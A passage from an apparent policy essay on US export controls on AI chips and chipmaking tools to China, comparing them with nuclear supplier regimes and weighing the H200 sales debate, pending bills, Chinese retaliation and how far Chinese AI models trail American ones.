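ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its revenue in 2026. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), the bill puts up to $9 billion of sales at risk. JPMorgan estimates that the bill could reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 per cent (reported in 葉, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*, 2026). ASML could probably make up some of the lost sales elsewhere, because it expects demand to exceed its output for the next two years.

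The American sponsors have a commercial motive too. In the full title of their announcement, Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, they also promise a level playing field for American technology. Wolf's view is that this is fair, since American toolmakers gave up sales that their Dutch and Japanese rivals kept. But the Dutch government could see this as Washington using security law to settle a trade complaint.

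The Dutch government has its own export controls and doesn't claim that every sale to China is harmless. Its dispute with Washington is largely over who decides which sales to allow. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* that a foreign ministry spokesperson called controls that reach across borders "unacceptable between partners". A dispute over authority leaves room for a deal, but the Europeans lack a clear negotiating partner. The White House says only that the bill is Congress's initiative, according to a European official quoted by 葉.

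### How China hits back

Libya and Pakistan had little that nuclear suppliers needed. China refines around 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, and dominates the supply of several other metals that chipmakers and arms manufacturers need. In July 2023, days after the Dutch published their tool rules, Beijing announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences. On 3 December 2024, the day after Washington restricted HBM, Beijing banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

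China has also copied the American legal method. It has its own list of restricted foreign companies. In October 2025 it announced that some foreign-made goods would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. It suspended that rule a month later under a truce with President Trump. The United States also suspended a rule that would have extended its restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

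Chinese retaliation had already loosened the chip controls. In the summer of 2025 the Trump administration allowed sales of the H20 chip and of chip-design software to resume, reportedly in return for easier access to Chinese minerals. Lind and Mastanduno object that controls lose their security purpose once officials trade them for something else. Allies will also notice that Washington can make such a deal whenever it likes, while they may have to keep refusing sales and face China's anger.

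That anger can do economic damage. Beijing has told South Korean companies not to export goods containing Chinese rare earths to American arms makers. In the autumn of 2025, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips. China responded by blocking exports from the company's Chinese plant, and carmakers soon ran short of chips. The Netherlands suspended its order within weeks. The dispute wasn't about AI chips, but it showed Dutch ministers how much economic harm stricter tool controls might bring.

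China's threats have limits, because each time it cuts off supplies it encourages its customers to open mines and refineries elsewhere. The Chinese embassy's response to the three bills in July was also restrained. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) quotes a spokesman who warned of damage to supply chains but announced no countermeasure.

### How long pressure can stand in for consent

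The lesson that all suppliers must take part applies even more strongly to chips. The NSG can still work if some minor members break its rules, because most of its 48 members don't make enrichment equipment. With chipmaking tools, a single country outside the agreement could supply much of what the others refuse to sell. But having so few suppliers also makes agreement easier to reach. If the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Germany all agreed, their controls would cover nearly everything that China can't yet make.

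Without agreement, American pressure can last as long as companies lose more by defying Washington than by giving up their Chinese customers. In 1982 European companies obeyed their own governments, and the sanctions collapsed within months. When Trump restored sanctions on Iran in 2018, the EU ordered European companies to ignore them, but the French oil company Total and many others left Iran anyway because they couldn't risk their American business. Companies would be less willing to give up China, which is a far more valuable customer than Iran.

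ASML has even more reason than Total to obey. It builds the light sources for its machines in San Diego, and replacing them with a design free of American parts would take many years. American pressure over EUV machines could therefore probably remain effective into the 2030s, but makers of simpler tools could remove American parts much sooner. Something similar happened with satellites. The American share of the world market fell from 63 to 41 per cent between 1998 and 2005, after strict export rules led foreign buyers to avoid American components.

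American pressure is also better at stopping a sale than at getting help with enforcement. ASML can't hide an EUV machine from Washington, so a ban on shipping one needs little policing. Repairs to older machines, sales of spare parts and shipments of smuggled chips are much harder to detect from abroad, and policing them depends on Dutch customs officers, Japanese licensing officials and the police in Singapore and Malaysia. Governments that resent the rules can follow them exactly and still assign very few people to enforce them.

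## Stopping a rival or staying ahead

Nuclear suppliers try to keep a state from getting its first bomb. Their failures can be dated, as when North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, and every year before that counts as a success. Nobody can judge chip controls against China that way, because China already has advanced AI. American officials have mostly wanted to stay as far ahead of China as they can, so they have to measure success by how many months ahead they are.

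### Official aims that conflict

In September 2022, three weeks before the first chip rules, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Its earlier aim had been to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies. In October, BIS gave a narrower reason for the rules, saying that China was using such chips for weapons, military planning and surveillance.

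The second Trump administration added a third aim, which is to keep Chinese AI running on American chips. According to *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026), David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, thinks this gives Washington leverage and is better than pushing China into making its own chips. The three aims lead to different judgments about the same sale.

| Aim | What counts as success | Effect of selling H200s to a Chinese internet company |
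|---|---|---|
| Keep chips from China's military and police | They don't get to use them | Harmless if the buyer keeps the chips to itself |
| Keep the largest possible lead | China falls further behind | Harmful whoever the buyer is |
| Keep China dependent | Its developers stay with Nvidia | Helpful |

Officials have often pursued several of these goals at once. In July 2025, the administration's AI Action Plan called for denying foreign adversaries advanced computing power, and the same month the administration let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip to China.

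### What studies of nuclear supply found

Political scientists have tested whether nuclear supply matters by comparing many countries over several decades. Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) looked at "sensitive" assistance, meaning help designing a weapon, supplies of weapon-grade material, or help building an enrichment or reprocessing plant. Countries that received it were more likely to get the bomb than similar countries that did not.

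In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that even ordinary peaceful help made a weapons programme more likely, especially if the recipient later faced a military threat. Such help trained engineers and made a bomb look achievable. Kroenig replied that the danger came from sensitive nuclear help, and that most civil cooperation did not spread weapons.

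Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) explains why civil programmes might be safer than Fuhrmann's result suggests. A country with power reactors has more of the skills needed to build a bomb, but foreign governments watch it more closely and it has more to lose from sanctions. Miller found that these political effects largely offset the technical ones. In earlier work, he found that sanctions mostly worked as a threat, by deterring countries that depended on the United States from starting a weapons programme.

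Eliza Gheorghe's *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019) argues that when suppliers compete, a buyer can play them off against one another to get better technology with fewer conditions. Great powers can restrain that competition, but less effectively when they are rivals. Gheorghe uses this to explain why there are nine nuclear states today rather than 25 or more.

All of these results are weakened by the fact that the recipients were not a random sample. Governments that want a bomb look harder for help, and suppliers choose whom to help. Researchers can adjust for known differences between countries, but not for secret intentions. Still, they had data on more than a hundred countries over about 50 years, while the chip controls have one main target and four years of data.

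Kroenig's distinction is the most useful one for chips. Selling China an EUV machine would be like sensitive assistance, because it would help China produce its own chips. Selling finished chips is closer to selling reactor fuel, though chips don't need regular resupply. Miller's finding partly supports Sacks, since a country that depends on American supply has more to lose. But this holds only if Washington would restore supply to a country that behaved well.

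### The treaty's exchange, and whether chips have one

The NPT makes that kind of offer, giving members help with civil nuclear power in return for giving up the bomb. Its Article IV commits them to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and information. The bargain is possible because a country that buys its reactor fuel can have the main benefit, electricity, without the means to make a bomb. But the treaty has never fully separated civil from military uses. Iran, for example, has cited Article IV as its right to enrich uranium, a process that can also produce material for a bomb.

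China has no such offer on chips. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), a bill that Congress may soon pass, shows why one would be hard to make. Before approving a sale to China, officials would have to certify that the buyer does not support the Chinese military or intelligence services, a condition that a company could in principle meet. They would also have to certify that the sale will not harm the American lead in total installed computing power, and no promise by China could meet that condition. If the supplier's aim is to keep a lead, it can't offer chips in return for restraint, because the chips would reduce the lead.

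Friendly countries get something closer to an exchange. The bill would exempt approved American cloud companies from certain licences when they put chips in most other countries, as long as the companies keep ownership and control of them and have most of their computing power in the United States. The host country gets computing power nearby and in return accepts American control of the hardware, but neither country promises to limit the AI it develops.

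### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single index that accounts for how hard each test is. By that measure, every leading model since 2023 has been American. Up to December 2025, Chinese models took an average of seven months to reach the level of the best American models, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, revived the argument about whether China had caught up. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated a preliminary score for the model on Epoch AI's index and compared the result with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which gives more weight to everyday coding and agent tasks.

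| Measure of Kimi K3's position | Gap in months |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index, against the nearest American models | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Epoch AI's index, using trend lines for each country | 6.1 |
| Artificial Analysis, against the nearest American models | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis, using trend lines | 2.9 |

The choice of tests therefore matters. Moonshot published results on 35 tests, and Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. None of the 35 covered long documents or dangerous knowledge of biology and hacking, and few covered mathematics. On Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old American model.

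Even on one index, the margin of error is wide. The 90 per cent interval for Kimi K3's score covers about 4.3 points. Leading models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so 4.3 points equals nearly four months of progress, almost as much as the gap. Companies in both countries have also released newer models since July.

Other measurements give similar results. Epoch AI found that the best models with published weights, many of them Chinese, had trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January 2026. Stanford's AI Index reported that the top American model led the top Chinese one by only 2.7 per cent, according to Caixin Global (2026). That figure is a difference in scores, and even a small difference can take months to close.

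The true gap may be somewhat larger than these figures. scaling01 points out that American companies test their models for longer before release, hold back some of the strongest, and can run far more copies of each one.

### Why the lead is hard to credit to the controls

Chinese developers say a shortage of chips is holding them back. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the embargo on high-end chips was the company's problem and that money never had been. Khawam reports that in January 2026 Alibaba's top AI scientist put the chance of a Chinese company leading the world in AI within five years at 20 per cent at most, mainly because of the shortage. FDD Action (2026), a Washington group that supports tighter controls, quotes a Chinese estimate that American computing power may be "one to two orders of magnitude larger than ours".

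These statements are good evidence that chips are scarce in China, but they don't show how much of the scarcity is due to export controls. Americans have also invested far more. Private AI investment in the United States was $285.9 billion, according to the latest Stanford report. The previous year's edition put the American total at nearly 12 times China's, though such figures leave out much of what the Chinese state spends.

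The measured gap is also much smaller than the difference in hardware would suggest. The United States has received about seven times as much new AI computing power as China since 2022. If training runs grow fivefold a year and computing power alone decided the result, China should be:

log(7.2) ÷ log(5) ≈ 1.2 years, or about 15 months behind

China is four to seven months behind on Epoch AI's index. The gap may be this small partly because China concentrates its chips on a few developers and partly because its engineers are skilled. A follower also has an easier job, because it can read published research, see which ideas worked and train on the output of the leader's models. Any of these factors could hide a large effect of the controls, since without the controls the gap might have closed altogether.

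Epoch AI's comparison also lacks a clean baseline from before the controls. It begins in 2023, after the first rules, but Nvidia could legally sell China its powerful H800 until October of that year, and Chinese companies used stockpiled memory into 2026. The full effect of the controls may only now be starting to appear. If so, the gap would keep growing after those stocks run out, especially if Chinese developers also lose some of the chips they rent abroad.

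### The argument over the H200

In December 2025, five months after lifting its ban on the H20, the Trump administration announced that it would allow exports of the much stronger H200 to China. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and charged a 25 per cent tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States, according to AsiaOne. Nvidia reported its first shipments only in August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*), and had stopped shipping the chips by November.

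Supporters of the sales argue that because the H200 is not Nvidia's best chip, China can buy it and still be behind, while American companies earn money that helps pay for the next generation. They also say the sales keep Chinese programmers using Nvidia's software instead of Huawei's. Jensen Huang called giving up the market "a disservice to our country", in an interview quoted by Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

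Opponents reply that China is limited mainly by how many good chips it can get, so every H200 helps. Khawam cites an estimate that the January rule's cap would have let China buy nearly 900,000 H200s. Janet Egan and James Sanders of CNAS doubt that anyone can verify the buyers' promises to keep the chips from the military. The Defense Department lists Tencent, one of the approved buyers, as a Chinese military company. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations concludes that no policy can both allow the sales and protect American security, and he would ban all AI chip exports to China.

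Opponents of selling H200s to China have the better argument about supply. Huawei is short of memory and can probably sell every chip it makes, so an imported H200 adds to China's total instead of replacing a Huawei chip. Wei Shaojun, a vice-chairman of China's semiconductor association, told state media that the purpose of importing Nvidia's chips was "to catch up better", which suggests that China doesn't intend to stay dependent on them.

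Supporters have a stronger case on the size of the risk. Adding 900,000 H200s to the roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents that China was already using would have raised the total by about a third. With training runs growing fivefold a year, that is worth about two months, or three and a half if they grow 2.5-fold. The actual sales were far smaller. At about $26,000 a chip, the $2.4 billion that Nvidia took in would have bought some 90,000 chips, about a tenth of Huawei's output for the year and worth one or two weeks. (These figures cover only training. The same chips would also let Chinese companies serve more users.)

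Beijing's import limits also went against both sides' predictions. China turned down chips that would have helped it, which is hard to reconcile with the view that it is desperate for them. Because it did so to avoid becoming dependent, the limits also count against Sacks's argument. McGuire thinks Beijing was bargaining for better chips.

### The AI Overwatch Act

Congress has responded by trying to take some of these decisions away from the president. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 in January 2026 to approve its version of the AI Overwatch Act. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the Senate version in April, with Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, among the co-sponsors. The Senate bill sorts chips into two groups and would require Commerce to deny every licence for the more powerful chips.

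| Chip | TPP | Treatment in the Senate bill as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,370 | Notice to Congress, because of its fast memory |
| H200 | About 15,800 | Notice to Congress |
| B300 (Blackwell) | About 56,000 | No sales |
| Any new data-centre chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 | 4,800 or more | No sales |

The last row is meant to stop Nvidia from designing another chip to fit just under the upper limit of 21,000. The memory test closes the gap that allowed H20 exports in 2024. The bill would also cancel existing licences and freeze new ones until the administration sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. In that strategy, the administration would have to examine whether China would make fewer chips of its own if it could buy American ones. This is the main factual question in the H200 debate, and it would be sensible to answer it before setting the policy.

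For the weaker group, Congress would get 30 days to block a sale, a procedure borrowed from the law on arms exports. Members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions against arms sales since the 1970s, and Khawam finds that none has stopped a sale, because the president can veto them. The delay mostly gives opponents time to make a deal embarrassing.

The version now heading for the annual defence bill appears to be softer on Blackwell. The April text had no end date for the ban, but Faisal reports that negotiators have agreed on a ban of at least 18 months. If it began at the end of December 2026, it could expire in mid-2028, when Blackwell chips would be about three and a half years old. That is close to the age at which developers usually stop using a design for their largest training runs. An expiry date makes sense for a control meant to protect a lead, because the seller should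 have something much better by then, but it would make no sense for weapon-grade uranium, which will be just as useful in 2028 as it is now.

In November, news broke of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. Lawmakers and advocates said this made the bill more likely to pass, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026). On 3 December senators from both parties questioned Huang about smuggling and Megaspeed (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). The defence bill still awaits its final votes. A similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, passed the Senate in 2025, but negotiators dropped it from that year's defence bill after Nvidia and the White House lobbied against it.

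### What a lead is for

A lead of a few months is worth having only if someone uses it. The clearest example so far is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability. In April 2026 Anthropic gave it first to selected organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their software. In July scaling01 estimated that Chinese developers would match it between December 2026 and March 2027, which would give defenders eight to 11 months from April. Even one extra month would help someone repairing a power grid's software.

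In an April 2025 essay, Dario Amodei argued that well-enforced export controls could give democracies a lead of one to two years, and that developers could also use part of that lead to learn to understand their models before building much more powerful ones. The measured lead is far shorter, so developers would have less time to do this.

The developers also compete with one another. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol about a month after Anthropic released Fable 5, so an American company that paused for three months would fall behind another American company long before a Chinese one caught up. A national lead gives companies time for caution only if the leading ones slow down together, and export controls don't make them do that. The government would have to require it, or the companies would have to agree to it.

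Without such an arrangement, a narrow lead may make things worse. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams racing to build a powerful AI, where a team can go faster by taking less care. The smaller the leader's lead, the less care it can take and still win. The danger also grows the more each team would hate to lose to another. Chip controls could therefore reduce the risk by widening the gap, or increase it by convincing both governments that they are in a race only one can win, and the model can't show which effect is larger.

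A country can also lead in building models without leading in their use. The AI Index ranks China ahead in industrial robots and highly cited research. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) argues that stopping leaks in the chip trade would not solve this deeper problem of competitiveness. If the aim is economic strength, a country that uses slightly older models in all its factories may do better than one that has the best model but few people using it.

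### Small states and non-state groups

For terrorists, criminal gangs and small hostile states, the aim of chip controls is much closer to that of nuclear controls. It is to keep such a group from ever getting AI that can help it build a biological weapon or shut down a hospital network. Whether the group is seven months or two years behind the best American model hardly matters.

Chip controls should easily stop these groups from training a leading model, because none of them can make advanced chips and an order for 100,000 would be hard to hide. But they can run someone else's published model instead, which takes only about 16 H100s. Those chips cost around half a million dollars and would be very hard to keep from a determined buyer. If models with published weights stay about four months behind closed ones, most of the dangerous abilities will be available to download soon after they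 first appear, unless developers remove them or stop publishing weights.

China's help would be valuable because its companies publish many of the strongest open models and it is starting to make more of its own chips. Gheorghe's work suggests that such help is less likely while the two powers are intense rivals. But one encouraging precedent is that the Soviet Union helped found the Nuclear Suppliers Group while CoCom was denying it Western computers.
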